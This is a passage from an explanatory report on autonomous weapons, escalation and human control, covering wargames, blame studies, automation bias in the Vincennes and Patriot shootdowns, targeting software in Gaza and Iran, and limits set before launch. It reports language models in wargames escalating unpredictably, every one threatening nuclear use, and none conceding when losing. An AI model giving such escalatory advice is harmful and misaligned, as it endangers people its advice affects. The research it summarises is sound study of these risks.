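2. The president then used the weapon whatever the team had advised. It misfired and killed members of the Chinese militia.
3. The teams planned their next steps. They faced either a China that wanted to escalate or one that wanted to preserve the status quo, again at random.

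Neither the weapon's accuracy nor the crew's training had a detectable effect on what the teams recommended, but China's behaviour did affect their choices after the misfire. With only about 12 teams for each combination of accuracy and training, the experiment could have missed a modest effect. Still, the result gives some reason to doubt that officials will supervise a weapon more closely when it is less reliable. The players also represented the side that had made the mistake, so the game can't show whether China would have accepted that the misfire was a mistake.

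Lamparth and colleagues gave the same scenario to language models, whose answers could be more aggressive than those of the human teams. More recent games use only language models as players. *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) discusses a set of games by Kenneth Payne of King's College London, 95% of which involved tactical nuclear strikes. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026), however, AI players avoided war in the first run of a border crisis between two nuclear-armed states. Such games are relevant to whether leaders should let a language model choose their strategy, which is a separate question from how a drone reacts to a radar lock.

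### Error, order or probe

An autonomous weapon can also cause a crisis with a single attack, such as the one on the truck, which killed five people. The neighbour's government has to decide whether the attack was a mistake, was ordered, or was a probe, meaning a deniable attack meant to test its reaction. One motive for a probe, according to CNAS, is that forcing a rival's uncrewed systems to react can reveal how they are programmed or how their operators are trained.

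Brookings, a Washington research institute, lists other possibilities: errors in an AI model that people can identify, errors that they can't, and signals distorted by natural causes. It also lists ways governments could deliberately cause a crisis, including by disrupting how an AI system functions. If a third country had tampered with the drone's software, the government that owned the drone might be as puzzled as its neighbour.

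A government can hardly prove that its software was at fault. According to CNAS, a rival can't readily check a system's degree of autonomy or its programmed rules for using force. In 2016, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, raised the idea of a "black box" that would record why a weapon acted as it did. But the weapon's owner would hold the recording and could alter it, and releasing it could show an enemy how the weapon chooses targets. The recording may also not survive. In Leys's submersible scenario, the conflict begins when an American drone fires on a Chinese air-defence system. The clash destroys both machines and their logs, and each government accuses the other.

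A government that made a mistake will probably claim a malfunction, but so will one that sent a probe. Because the claim takes only a press statement, it does little to distinguish them. A step that demands more of the government might, and Leys suggests international inspections of the weapon or withdrawing similar weapons from the area. On the border, the first state could ground its drones for a month. A state that only wanted to watch the border could accept this more easily than one that was testing its neighbour before pushing further.

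A government may also accept a doubtful claim because it wants to avoid a war. Leys imagines a Russian air-defence battery in Syria shooting down a Turkish military jet with prominent politicians aboard. Russia says it suspects that its autonomous targeting system malfunctioned, and Turkey demands that the United States act against Russia under the NATO treaty. The United States can't check Russia's claim, but can use it as a reason to seek a diplomatic solution. "If there is no one to blame, there is no one to bomb," Leys writes. He accepts that leaders may still hold the weapon's owner responsible and retaliate to protect their credibility. The excuse is therefore most useful to leaders who already want to avoid fighting, and it would be harder to accept after a second incident in the same place.

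### When a promise of approval makes an accident look deliberate

A state that promises human approval for every attack makes a real accident harder to explain. If one of its drones destroys a truck of road workers, a neighbouring state can reasonably assume that someone approved the strike. The state that made the promise must then admit either that it was untrue or that a person made a terrible mistake, and both explanations sound like excuses.

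Suppose that without human approval, 100 attacks would consist of 50 errors, 30 orders and 20 probes. The government claims a malfunction after every error and every probe, but after only six of the ordered attacks, because it usually wants credit for those. The rival hears 76 claims, of which 50, or about 66%, are true. Now suppose the government introduces human approval and the rival believes that it prevents 40 of the 50 errors. The rival then expects 36 claims, of which 10 are true, so it gives any particular claim about a 28% chance of being true.

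Suppose also that the chance of retaliation equals the rival's estimate that the attack was deliberate.

| Human approval | Errors that still happen | Chance of retaliation for each | Errors that lead to retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 34% | about 17 |
| Works as promised | 10 | 72% | about 7 |
| Nominal, but the rival trusts it | 40 | 72% | about 29 |

Human approval that works more than halves the number of errors that lead to retaliation, although each remaining error is about twice as dangerous. Approval that is only nominal is worse than none, because most of the errors still happen and the rival no longer believes they are errors. How often operators miss such errors therefore affects the rival's response as well as the people in the truck.

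The result also depends on how the rival decides whether to retaliate. If it retaliated whenever it thought an attack was more likely deliberate than not, it would overlook all 50 errors in the first row and retaliate for all 10 in the second, so even good supervision would lead to more retaliation. Real governments probably follow something between these two rules and also consider how many people died. A government could reduce the problem by describing its supervision accurately, including how it can fail. The Pentagon official's assurance that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions makes the problem worse, because a rival could quote it after an accident.

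### Who gets the blame

Experiments on blame give some idea of whether the public would accept a malfunction as an excuse. In *Who's to Blame?*, Meier, Wylie and Laham ran three studies in which people judged short stories about driving, medicine and military decisions. In the first two, participants blamed an agent more if it broke a norm than if it followed one, whether the agent was a person or a machine. In the third, blaming one agent more meant blaming the other less. A government that persuades people that its software was responsible may therefore reduce the blame on its operator.

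People also seem to blame machines more when they see them as highly autonomous than when a human supervises them, according to research reviewed in *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023). Most of this work concerns civilian settings such as bail decisions, and the results vary. In some studies people reacted less strongly to a biased decision when an algorithm had made it, but after a self-driving car killed a pedestrian, people vandalised other self-driving cars.

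Leaders may not escape blame for an attack by attributing it to a malfunction. Leys cites earlier research in which autonomous weapons did not reduce how far people held civilian and military leaders responsible for bad outcomes such as a lethal malfunction. The public may excuse the operator and still blame whoever chose to deploy the weapon. If a rival's public reasons the same way, blaming the machine would do little to reduce the demand for retaliation.

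Surveys also suggest that people care how likely the weapons are to make mistakes. In a 2013 American poll that Leys reports, 55% opposed autonomous weapons and 26% supported them. A later study found more approval when the questions presented the weapons as saving soldiers' lives and as inevitable in other countries. *Algorithmic Aversion?*, an experiment with 999 Americans, found that attitudes depended on how error-prone people believed the weapons were. A follow-up in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China, *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, found that people in all four countries responded similarly to the risk of hitting the wrong target.

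These experiments measure blame and approval, which are only indirect evidence about retaliation. Some also ask about the respondents' own side. For example, Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer asked Americans how much they blamed drone operators for a mistake that killed civilians, in *The political viability of AI on the battlefield* (2025). An experiment closer to the border example would tell people that a foreign drone had killed five of their citizens. It would vary only whether the drone's owner blamed the software, blamed an operator or admitted giving the order, and then ask respondents whether their own government should strike back.

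## What operators do when asked to approve a machine's choice

Human approval reduces mistaken attacks only if operators notice the mistakes and stop them. Experiments and accidents with air-defence missiles give some idea of how well they do this. There is less evidence about the software that armies now use to propose thousands of targets.

### What a veto needs

In the border example, the operator had fifteen seconds to cancel a drone's attack on a truck. The operator would have needed five things to use that veto well.

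1. Information. The operator saw a blurred heat image from the drone's own camera, and so could check the drone's conclusion only against the data that had misled it.
2. Understanding. An operator who knows that the software tends to mistake trucks loaded with pipes for rocket launchers can look for pipes. One who doesn't know this has no reason to doubt a confident label.
3. Time. The exchange that later broke out on the border was too fast for any operator, and real systems can be as quick. Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, put the time from detection to firing at about six seconds for many of the guns and missiles that defend ships and bases at close range.
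4. Authority. The operator must have the right to refuse, and must be able to reach any superior whose decision is needed. In January 2020 an Iranian air-defence crew shot down a Ukrainian airliner over Tehran, killing 176 people. By the Iranian account, the crew had tried to ask for authorisation and could not get through.
5. Willingness to refuse. An operator with the other four may still approve an attack because refusing feels more dangerous.

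It is hard to make operators willing to refuse a machine's choice to fire, because a wrong refusal can kill them. Suppose an air-defence officer with a crew of 20 sees a radar track that is either an incoming missile or a neighbour's patrol plane with two people aboard. Holding fire would lead to 20 deaths if the track is a missile, and firing would lead to two if it is the plane. Counting only those deaths, the officer should hold fire only if at least 91% sure that the track is the plane. Now add a 5% chance that shooting down the plane starts a border war that kills 1,000 people. Shooting it down would then lead to 52 deaths on average, and the officer should hold fire if more than 28% sure that it is the plane. But the officer probably doesn't know the risk of war and is in the same bunker as the crew, which makes it harder to hold fire.

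### Automation bias, boredom and overload

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. An operator may act on wrong advice or fail to act because no alert appeared. The opposite error, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's advice when it deserves trust.

More reliable machines can make automation bias worse, because their supervisors have little reason to keep checking them. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) quotes a 2016 research review which found that people made more automation bias errors with software that was always highly accurate than with software whose accuracy varied.

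The more reliable program may still be safer overall. Suppose one program makes 10 errors in 1,000 proposals and its supervisor catches three, while another makes 50 and its supervisor catches 40. Seven errors get through with the first program and ten with the second. But the first supervisor catches only 30% of errors. At that rate, if the program meets conditions its designers did not foresee and makes 200 errors, about 140 will get through.

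Boredom has a similar effect. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) draws on more than 35 years of experience with the Patriot missile and other air-defence systems, much of it as a US Army psychologist. He recalls a general asking how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley thinks people are very poor at this and that armies are unrealistic to expect it. Automation also takes away the routine work that would teach operators how the system behaves, so they are out of practice when something odd happens.

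When an emergency comes, the operator suddenly has too much to do. An automated system has more components than the one it replaced, so there are more readings to follow. After doing almost nothing all night, the operator has to work out what the system is doing, whether it is right and how to stop it, all at once.

### An experiment in nine countries

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; published in a journal in 2024) tested how readily people defer to AI in a military task. The study surveyed about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries: Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States.

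1. Participants learned to tell their own country's military aircraft from an enemy's by features such as the shape of the tail. They practised on five pictures and learned after each whether they were right.
2. They then had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten more aircraft, with some features partly or wholly hidden.
3. After most of their answers they received a second opinion, which was right or wrong at random. The survey attributed it to either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and described this adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing.
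4. They could then keep their answer or change it.

Participants in Horowitz and Kahn's study changed 23% of the answers on which they received advice. When the advice came from AI, the rate varied with their background in AI, a score that combined knowledge, familiarity and experience. Horowitz and Kahn estimate that the rate was 20% for people with the least background, peaked at 25% for those in the middle of the range, and fell to 16% for those with the most. Their explanation is that novices distrust AI, people who know a little overestimate it, and people who know a lot have learned when to doubt it.

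These differences are modest, and they measure reliance rather than error, because a changed answer counted the same whether the advice was right or wrong. The average participant had identified only 2.65 of the five practice aircraft correctly, little better than guessing, and someone guessing has good reason to listen to a well-tested adviser. Skill reduced reliance. Participants who got every practice picture right changed 18% of their answers after AI advice, while those who got none right changed more than 25%.

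The design may understate the problem for real operators. Participants committed to an answer before seeing the advice, whereas operators usually see the machine's proposal first. Participants also had nothing to lose by disagreeing.

### Four minutes aboard the Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship carried Aegis, a system that tracks aircraft and ships and controls the ship's weapons. The crew was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time and mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter coming to attack.

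The crew had reason to fear hesitating. A year earlier, the captain of another American ship, the USS Stark, had watched an Iraqi jet for an hour and decided not to fire. The jet hit the Stark with two missiles and killed 37 sailors. The United States then gave its captains more freedom to shoot.

According to Bode and Watts, Aegis showed the airliner climbing, but the captain's crew told him it was descending, as an attacking aircraft might. A changed track number seems to be part of the reason. Aegis had first called the airliner track 4474, then automatically renumbered it 4131 and gave the old number to an American aircraft that was landing on a carrier. The captain didn't know this, and anyone who looked up 4474 would have found a descending aircraft.

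The crew could have checked the altitude on the display, but the officer responsible for air defence did not. Aegis could not tell them the type of aircraft, so they had to judge that themselves. They radioed several warnings and treated the silence as a sign of hostility, although an airliner's pilot might not have been listening on those channels. The airliner appeared on radar at 10:47, and the captain decided to fire at 10:51.

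A nearby frigate, the USS Sides, received the same radar data but had no Aegis system of its own. Its captain thought the aircraft wasn't behaving like a fighter. His specialists recognised the aircraft's civilian identification code almost at the moment the Vincennes fired.

Kahn and colleagues write that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as an airliner and that the crew rejected the finding. The Pentagon's inquiry, as quoted by Bode and Watts, found instead that Aegis could not determine aircraft types. The screen showed the correct altitude, but the crew expected an attack and believed something else, so on either account they did not trust the machine too much.

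### A second look that fired a missile

The Patriot accidents are closer to automation bias. A Patriot battery can run with a human in the loop or, in automatic mode, on the loop, in which case it fires unless a person stops it. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriots shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three crew members. These were two of only 11 Patriot engagements in the war.

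In the first accident, the system classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars such as the battery's own. The crew sent an electronic signal that friendly aircraft should answer automatically, and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide whether to fire. A 22-year-old lieutenant fresh out of training made the decision.

Both pieces of evidence were weaker than they looked. The classification rule covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world, not just those Iraq was known to have, so a friendly jet was more likely to match it. The identification signal had performed poorly in many exercises. The Army knew about such problems, but according to Bode and Watts, the crew lacked the information and expertise to overrule the system.

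Commanders then kept the Patriot launchers on standby to give people a second chance to check a target. No launcher could fire until someone switched it to ready. On 2 April, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. An officer at the battalion's command post ordered the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare to fire. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. With no ballistic missile to home in on, its missile hit an F-18.

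An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer because there had been enough evidence to abort the missile in flight. Hawley thinks this was unfair because the crews trusted the system, as the Army had trained them to do. After the Patriot's apparent success in the 1991 Gulf War, the Army had cut crews' training and experience. Hawley had warned of the dangers in an unpublished paper in 1992. He concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automatic, even if the rules require human control.

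Between the two accidents, a Patriot radar locked onto an American F-16, and the pilot attacked the battery. The incident didn't escalate because the battery was also American. If it had belonged to a rival, the same mistake could have started a fight between two states.

### What Bode and Watts conclude from air defence

Bode and Watts catalogued the automated functions of 28 air-defence systems and studied several shootdowns in detail, including those by the Vincennes, the Patriots and the Iranian crew in 2020. They conclude that human control has become "meaningless" in some situations. A series of fairly small upgrades has turned crews from active controllers into monitors. The crew's remaining job is small but "impossibly complex", because people who do little most of the time must suddenly second-guess a calculation they don't understand.

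They also argue that armies have come to treat this reduced role as normal without openly deciding it was acceptable. They want a treaty to require that operators understand how the system chooses targets, understand the situation around them, and be able to scrutinise its decisions. They consider good training necessary but not sufficient.

The accidents are weaker evidence for this conclusion than the catalogue's timings. Bode and Watts chose cases in which control failed, so those cases can't show how often crews rightly held fire. Their catalogue comes from public sources, which rarely reveal crews' orders. The Vincennes also fits the conclusion poorly, since its crew had four minutes and a correct altitude reading. Still, a crew with six seconds can do little, however well trained it is and even if everything else is in order.

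### Targeting software in Gaza and Iran

Air-defence crews hurry because something may be about to hit them. Staff who review lists of buildings or people to attack often face less pressure from the enemy, so their haste is more a matter of choice.

According to early reports on Lavender, the Israeli system that proposed human targets in Gaza, operators had only seconds to decide on a strike. Kahn and colleagues, citing a *Washington Post* investigation from December 2024, think this was probably wrong. They believe Israel's use of Lavender reflected how much confidence in a target its commanders required before a strike.

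The two accounts imply different remedies. If operators had only seconds, more time might have saved lives. If commanders had accepted too low a level of certainty, reviewing proposals one at a time couldn't correct that, because an operator could spend an hour confirming that a proposal met the standard and still approve a strike on the wrong person.

In the most recent large case, the American air campaign against Iran in 2026, officials confirmed that AI sped up the work and asserted that people kept the final say. On 11 March Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the Middle East, said that AI tools could cut tasks from hours or days to seconds. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, quotes him as saying that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". DefenseScoop reported that he did not identify the systems. On 16 April he told a Pentagon briefing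 that "humans are always in the loop in this process", according to New Kerala's *US highlights AI use in Iran operations* (2026). His command reported striking 1,000 targets on the first day and more than 13,000 by 9 April, according to Vision of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare*.

Most information about the software comes from journalists and researchers. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior American officials as saying that the Pentagon used the Maven Smart System to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons for them. Maven, built by the American company Palantir, combines satellite pictures, drone video and other intelligence. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* puts the first day's total at ten times what was possible before Maven. The National's *AI at war in Iran* (2026) adds that Maven contained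 Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, which summarised intelligence and generated targets. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ also reported that Maven used Claude.

How well people reviewed the proposals is harder to establish. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. Fifty people working 12 hours each could have spent 36 minutes on every target, but five people would have had less than four. Staff may also have approved many of the targets before the war began. An assurance that humans make the final decision is true in all of these cases, so it doesn't show how carefully they reviewed each target.

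Smaller staffs are another reason for caution. CSET says that several years before the war, an Army corps used Maven to do with 20 people what had taken 2,000 in 2003. A computer presumably does some of that work better, but any of the 2,000 might have noticed that something was wrong.

On the first day of the campaign, bombing destroyed a primary school in the Iranian city of Minab and killed more than 170 people, mostly students. This was the campaign's worst known error, and it may have had nothing to do with AI. Klare cites a *New York Times* report in which American officials said an investigation, still under way, had found the United States responsible. That finding doesn't show whether software proposed the target or how closely anyone checked it.

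### How many errors get through

A reviewer who receives 30 proposals in ten minutes has 20 seconds for each. Spending five minutes on each would take one reviewer two and a half hours, and finishing within the ten minutes would take 15 reviewers.

To see what hurried review could cost, suppose that a tenth of the software's proposals are wrong. The figures are invented.

| Proposals | Wrong proposals | Share of errors that reviewers catch | Wrong attacks |
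|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 80% | 2 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 80% | 20 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 20% | 80 |

Suppose 10% of the targets an army prepares are wrong. Out of 1,000 targets, careful reviewers who catch 80% of the errors allow 20 wrong attacks, while careless reviewers who catch 20% allow 80, so careful review prevents 60 more. But if the army used to prepare only 100 targets, equally careful reviewers allowed just two wrong attacks, a tenth as many. To get back to two, they would now have to catch 98% of the errors.

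A second reviewer who also catches 80% of errors, working from separate evidence, would cut the 20 wrong attacks to four. But if both reviewers look at the same picture and misread the same shadows, there are still 20.

Careful reviewers also reject some correct proposals. If they turn down a tenth of the 900 correct ones, the army loses 90 targets while preventing 80 mistakes. A commander in a hurry may tell them to be less strict.

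If one wrong attack in 50 hits something a rival government can't overlook, such as an embassy or a neutral ship, 80 wrong attacks would cause an average of 1.6 crises and 20 would cause 0.4. Correct attacks could cause crises too, and a reviewer who checks only whether the software identified the target correctly would approve all of them.

### Advice from language models

A commander can also ask a language model what to do next, and would then need to know whether its advice leans towards escalation. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera and colleagues, 2024) had five models each play eight imaginary countries, and all five escalated in ways that were hard to predict. In Lamparth and colleagues' Taiwan game, too, models could be more aggressive than human experts. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), the study behind Kenneth Payne's nuclear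 games, tested newer models, and every one threatened nuclear use. Tactical nuclear strikes were less common, although the models were often willing to launch them, and all-out nuclear war was rare. On the study's scale, 450 or more meant using tactical nuclear weapons and 1,000 meant all-out nuclear war. GPT-5.2 chose 950 in one game and 725 in another, but the simulation, which sometimes made a move more severe at random, raised both to 1,000. No model made even a symbolic concession when it was losing. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) extends such tests to arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. Payne's results show what advice a commander might receive, but no human had to approve the moves, so the games don't show whether a commander would follow it.

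### Whether people can review better

Armies can train reviewers, redesign their screens or slow down the reviews. The best evidence is for training. In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues repeated the aircraft experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy, where students learn about AI as well as warfare. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the nine-country survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

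In the easier rounds, cadets switched to a wrong answer on AI advice 3.9% of the time, compared with 9.0% for the other group. In only the rounds with wrong advice, the rates were about 8% and 18% after adjusting for skill, age and other differences. Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was well tested as when it was still in testing, while the other group changed theirs at almost the same rate in both cases.

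Both groups reportedly rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds, but that figure is probably too high. The analysis covers about as many rounds as there were easier rounds with AI advice, so it seems to include people who already had the right answer and had no reason to change it. Taken at face value, the matching rates would mean that training does not reduce algorithm aversion.

The experiment can't prove that training made the difference. West Point selects its students, and the cadets took the survey three years after the other group, when AI was more familiar. They were also classifying pictures in a course survey rather than in combat. Still, the result shows that automation bias varies a good deal between groups, which is encouraging for efforts to reduce it.

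After 2003 the Army began teaching Patriot crews to question the system's classifications, using cases like the two accidents. But Hawley reports that the Army did not lengthen the training much and still moved people to other jobs before they became expert. Similar errors kept occurring in tests when events departed from the script.

Different improvements to operators' screens address different failures. After the Vincennes disaster, the US Navy spent seven years on research that led to changes in the Aegis displays. The maker of the Crotale, a French air-defence missile, says that an infrared camera lets operators see whether a radar track is a dangerous aircraft or a toy drone. Such a camera gives the operator evidence that doesn't come from the radar. Research that Kahn and colleagues cite suggests that designs work best when they make people verify the machine's output themselves, and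 that hard-to-follow explanations can increase misplaced trust.

Slowing down is the simplest remedy, but it can also be the riskiest. After the F-18 was lost, the Air Force barred Patriot crews from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. The Patriots did not fire again in that war, so they shot down no more friendly aircraft. But ballistic missiles often arrive too soon for a crew to ask permission, and the crews were lucky that no more came.

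People also make such mistakes without any automation. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes leading a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009, twenty hours into a firefight. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement, and his machine-gunners confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, and two Rangers were wounded. He thinks software that could flag contradictions between his sources might have helped, but he still wants a person to decide in ground combat, where so much depends on judging what people intend.

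Ramos accepts that autonomous weapons may work in less cluttered places, such as the open ocean. An article in War on the Rocks, a defence website, argues that a human in the loop is sometimes worse than no human at all, citing ship defences that must react faster than a person can. This is persuasive when a missile is seconds away and nothing else is in the sky. The Vincennes was also a ship defending itself, but it was near an airport that both airliners and fighters used.

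## Control through limits set before launch

The best argument for meaningful human control relies more on decisions made months or years before launch than on the crew's last-second veto. A crew with six seconds to stop a missile can do little, but by then engineers have chosen what its software will recognise, testers have judged whether it is reliable enough to use, and a commander has picked where and when to switch it on.

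Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* describes control as a chain of judgements by designers, commanders and operators, and argues that operators have the least control in some ways. An operator may be tired, overloaded or inclined to trust the machine, whereas a commander can often consult maps, lawyers and engineers before deciding what a weapon may attack, where and for how long. These earlier decisions can do more to prevent a bad attack than an operator's late attempt to stop one.

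Armed forces already control weapons this way. In *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020) found that every autonomous weapon then in use let people restrict where, when and for how long it operated, and what it attacked. They wrote the report for SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, and the International Committee of the Red Cross. They address the problem that an autonomous weapon attacks when something in its surroundings triggers it, so the person who switches it on doesn't know exactly what it will attack, when or where. People can reduce this uncertainty by limiting the weapon, controlling its surroundings or supervising it.

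The report proposes a general two-part test. The people using the weapon must be reasonably certain what effects it will have where they use it, and they must exercise judgement and intent over each attack. Earlier decisions can't replace control at the point of use. A designer can't know that a road crew will be working on a certain hillside on a given night, so a commander has to reconsider the limits for each mission.

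### Six limits and their military costs

Restricting the types of target a weapon may attack reduces the risk to everything else. In the border example, commanders could let the drones attack only a rocket launcher that is firing, rather than any armed vehicle. The truck of road workers would probably have survived, because it wasn't firing. But a real launcher could then fire before the drones attacked it. Such restrictions work best for things that civilians don't own, such as tanks, and worst for people. A soldier who surrenders immediately stops being a lawful target, and commanders who write a target list the day before can't know who will surrender. Boulanin and colleagues conclude that weapons aimed at people probably always need a human to supervise or approve their attacks.

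A limit on the area keeps the weapon away from places that nobody has checked. If the drones had to stay three kilometres behind the line, a gust of wind would be unlikely to push one across it, though they would see less of what the neighbour was doing. But a boundary on a map doesn't determine what the weapon finds inside it. The British Brimstone missile can search for targets within a "kill box" that an operator marks out. Amoroso and Tamburrini report in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* that an early version that worked only in this way was incompatible with the rules of engagement in Afghanistan. The Royal Air Force asked for a modified missile that let a person mark the target with a laser.

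The longer a weapon searches, the more its surroundings can change. Suppose a civilian truck resembling a launcher enters each square kilometre of the hills once every 500 hours on average, and the software attacks one such truck in ten. A drone that searches 40 square kilometres for ten hours will meet an average of 0.8 of these trucks and wrongly attack 0.08. A drone that searches 10 square kilometres for one hour will meet an average of 0.02 and wrongly attack 0.002.

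However, the army would need forty short flights to provide the same coverage as one long flight, and together they would meet the same 0.8 trucks. Shorter flights reduce mistakes only if people use the gaps between them to check what has changed. If people learned of half the trucks in advance and kept the drones away from them, the mistaken attacks would fall to 0.04.

A cap on the number of attacks limits how many times the software can repeat an error. If it mistakes every pipe truck for a launcher, four drones with two missiles each could destroy eight trucks before anyone works out what is wrong. If a person has to review each attack before the next, the drones can destroy only one truck before the first review. An enemy could exploit this cap by using a cheap decoy to draw the one attack the patrol is allowed before review. The drones also have to communicate with each other to share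 a cap. If jamming prevents this, each drone needs its own cap, and the four could make four mistakes.

Designers can also make a weapon deactivate itself, return to base or self-destruct when it malfunctions or leaves its permitted area. This shortens the time a faulty weapon is dangerous. But an enemy who can trigger this response can remove the weapon from the fight. For example, if drones return to base whenever they lose radio contact, an enemy can send them back by jamming the signal.

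Recall lets people stop a weapon when their plans change, for example after a ceasefire. It requires a working link, and may come too late for a missile already in the air. A time limit can partly substitute for it. In Leys's scenario, a submersible does not receive news of a ceasefire reached after two weeks, and sinks a Chinese cruiser. This would not have happened if its designers had made it disarm itself after a week at sea, but the US Navy would then have lost the use of it while the war was still going on.

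Militaries can compensate for a weapon's weaknesses by controlling the area where it operates. A navy can declare an exclusion zone and warn civilian ships to stay out. On land, armies have fenced and signposted minefields, but Boulanin and colleagues say that these measures were ineffective at protecting civilians. The Ottawa Treaty of 1997 prohibited anti-personnel mines. A state that closes part of a disputed territory to civilians is also asserting a right to control it, which may provoke the neighbour more than the weapons do.

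### The border patrol under strict limits

Suppose the commanders keep the drones three kilometres behind the line and let them attack only a launcher that is firing. Each drone may attack once and fly for up to an hour. It ignores radar locks and returns to base if it loses contact.

| Route to escalation | What the limits do | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|
| The leader sends an armed patrol | Nothing | The patrol still seems less risky than infantry |
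| A drone attacks a civilian truck | Make this much less likely | The software mistakes an explosion beside a truck for a launch |
| The drones and the neighbour's batteries exchange fire | Stop the drones from firing at a radar | A battery shoots down the drones |
| The neighbour mistakes an attack on a real launcher for an invasion | Allow fewer such attacks | The neighbour mobilises after one of them |
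| The leader wants to escalate | Nothing | Commanders loosen the limits on the leader's orders |
| The state responds to losing its drones | Nothing | The leader orders the bombing of a battery |

The limits mainly prevent accidental escalation. They also help a little to prevent inadvertent escalation, because a neighbour whose launcher was already firing has less reason to see the drone's attack as the start of an invasion.

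To keep these limits, commanders have to accept losing some drones. The 20-second exchange in the earlier example began because commanders would not accept such losses, and they had also set their rule about radar locks before launch. Planning in advance gives people time to think, but they may still choose a dangerous rule.

A neighbouring state can't see most of the limits set before launch. Its engineers might find a small battery in a drone's wreckage and work out that the drone could never have reached the capital. A line of code that keeps the drone behind the border is less reassuring, because the drone's owner can change the code overnight.

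### Five levels of control

Amoroso, a professor of international law, and Tamburrini, a philosopher of science and technology, think limits set before launch are rarely enough. They want humans to catch a weapon's mistakes before it harms civilians, to remain answerable for unlawful attacks, and to make the moral decision about whether someone dies. Their model ranks weapons by how much of the targeting a person does.

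| Level | Who selects and attacks | When the model allows it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A human selects the target and starts the attack | By default |
| 2 | Software suggests targets and a human chooses among them | By default |
| 3 | Software selects a target and a human must approve it | By agreed exception, such as for targets that people chose during planning |
| 4 | Software selects and attacks, and a human can stop it | By agreed exception, only for defence against objects such as incoming shells |
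| 5 | Software selects and attacks without further human involvement | Not allowed |

States would have to agree on each exception based on what the weapon attacks, where it operates and how it works. Anything they had not agreed on would stay at the first two levels. Limits on time and space can justify an attack without later supervision only if they are so tight that a human has in effect chosen the target. Amoroso and Tamburrini give the example of several missiles fired together at a particular line of enemy tanks. The missiles divide the tanks among themselves, but the person who fired them selected that line, so the attack counts as level 1.

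The border patrol would fail this test. Its drones loiter over hills that civilians use, looking for vehicles with people inside. These are reasons to have a human choose each target, so a fifteen-second veto would not be enough even with strict limits. The same state could, however, use a supervised gun to shoot down rockets aimed at its border post.

Choosing each target takes more people than watching a countdown. Boulanin and colleagues cite a formula by Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke for the number of humans that a group of robots needs:

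humans = vehicles + payloads + 1

The border patrol has one person but needs nine, counting each drone's weapons as one payload: four for the drones, four for the payloads, and one extra as a safety officer.

### What defeats the limits

Jamming prevents people from supervising or recalling drones, but a target list and a timer keep working. To keep an enemy from using a jammer to send the drones home, commanders have to let them continue their mission when nobody can stop them. Boulanin and colleagues advise commanders who expect jamming to tighten the other limits.

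Jamming can also weaken a limit on where a drone may operate, because the drone has to know its position to stay inside the boundary. According to IBTimes Australia's *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians*, Russia's V2U navigates by comparing camera images with stored photographs of the terrain, probably because Ukrainian jamming has made satellite navigation unreliable. A drone that matches its images to the wrong terrain could cross a border without its software detecting the error.

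Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) points out that a flight without a link to an operator may leave no operator's log or video. A government trying to convince its neighbour that an attack was an error would then have even less evidence to offer.

The surroundings can also change after launch. The newer version of Israel's Harpy can search for enemy radars for up to nine hours. If the enemy moves a mobile radar next to a school in the eighth hour, the drone can attack it there without breaking any of its limits on target type, area or time.

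Software trained on examples can fail in ways its designers did not foresee. Amoroso and Tamburrini recall tests in which image-recognition programs mistook school buses for ostriches and turtles for rifles. Testing reduces this danger, but it takes many tests to rule out even fairly common errors. A program that makes a mistake 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of getting through 300 independent trials without one, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. A perfect score over 300 trials is therefore good evidence only that the error rate is below about 1%, and only in conditions like those of the trials. Snow, smoke or a new kind of camouflage may produce a different rate. Just Security's article argues for control through design and planning but concedes that no testing can predict every outcome, especially against an enemy who adapts. Software updates can also make earlier test results out of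 date.

Physical limits such as fuel are crude, but they don't depend on the software recognising anything, and they still work when the communications link is down. A drone with fuel for an hour will come down after about an hour, even if it has mistaken a bus for a launcher.

### Reports from Bakhmut and Zaporizhzhia

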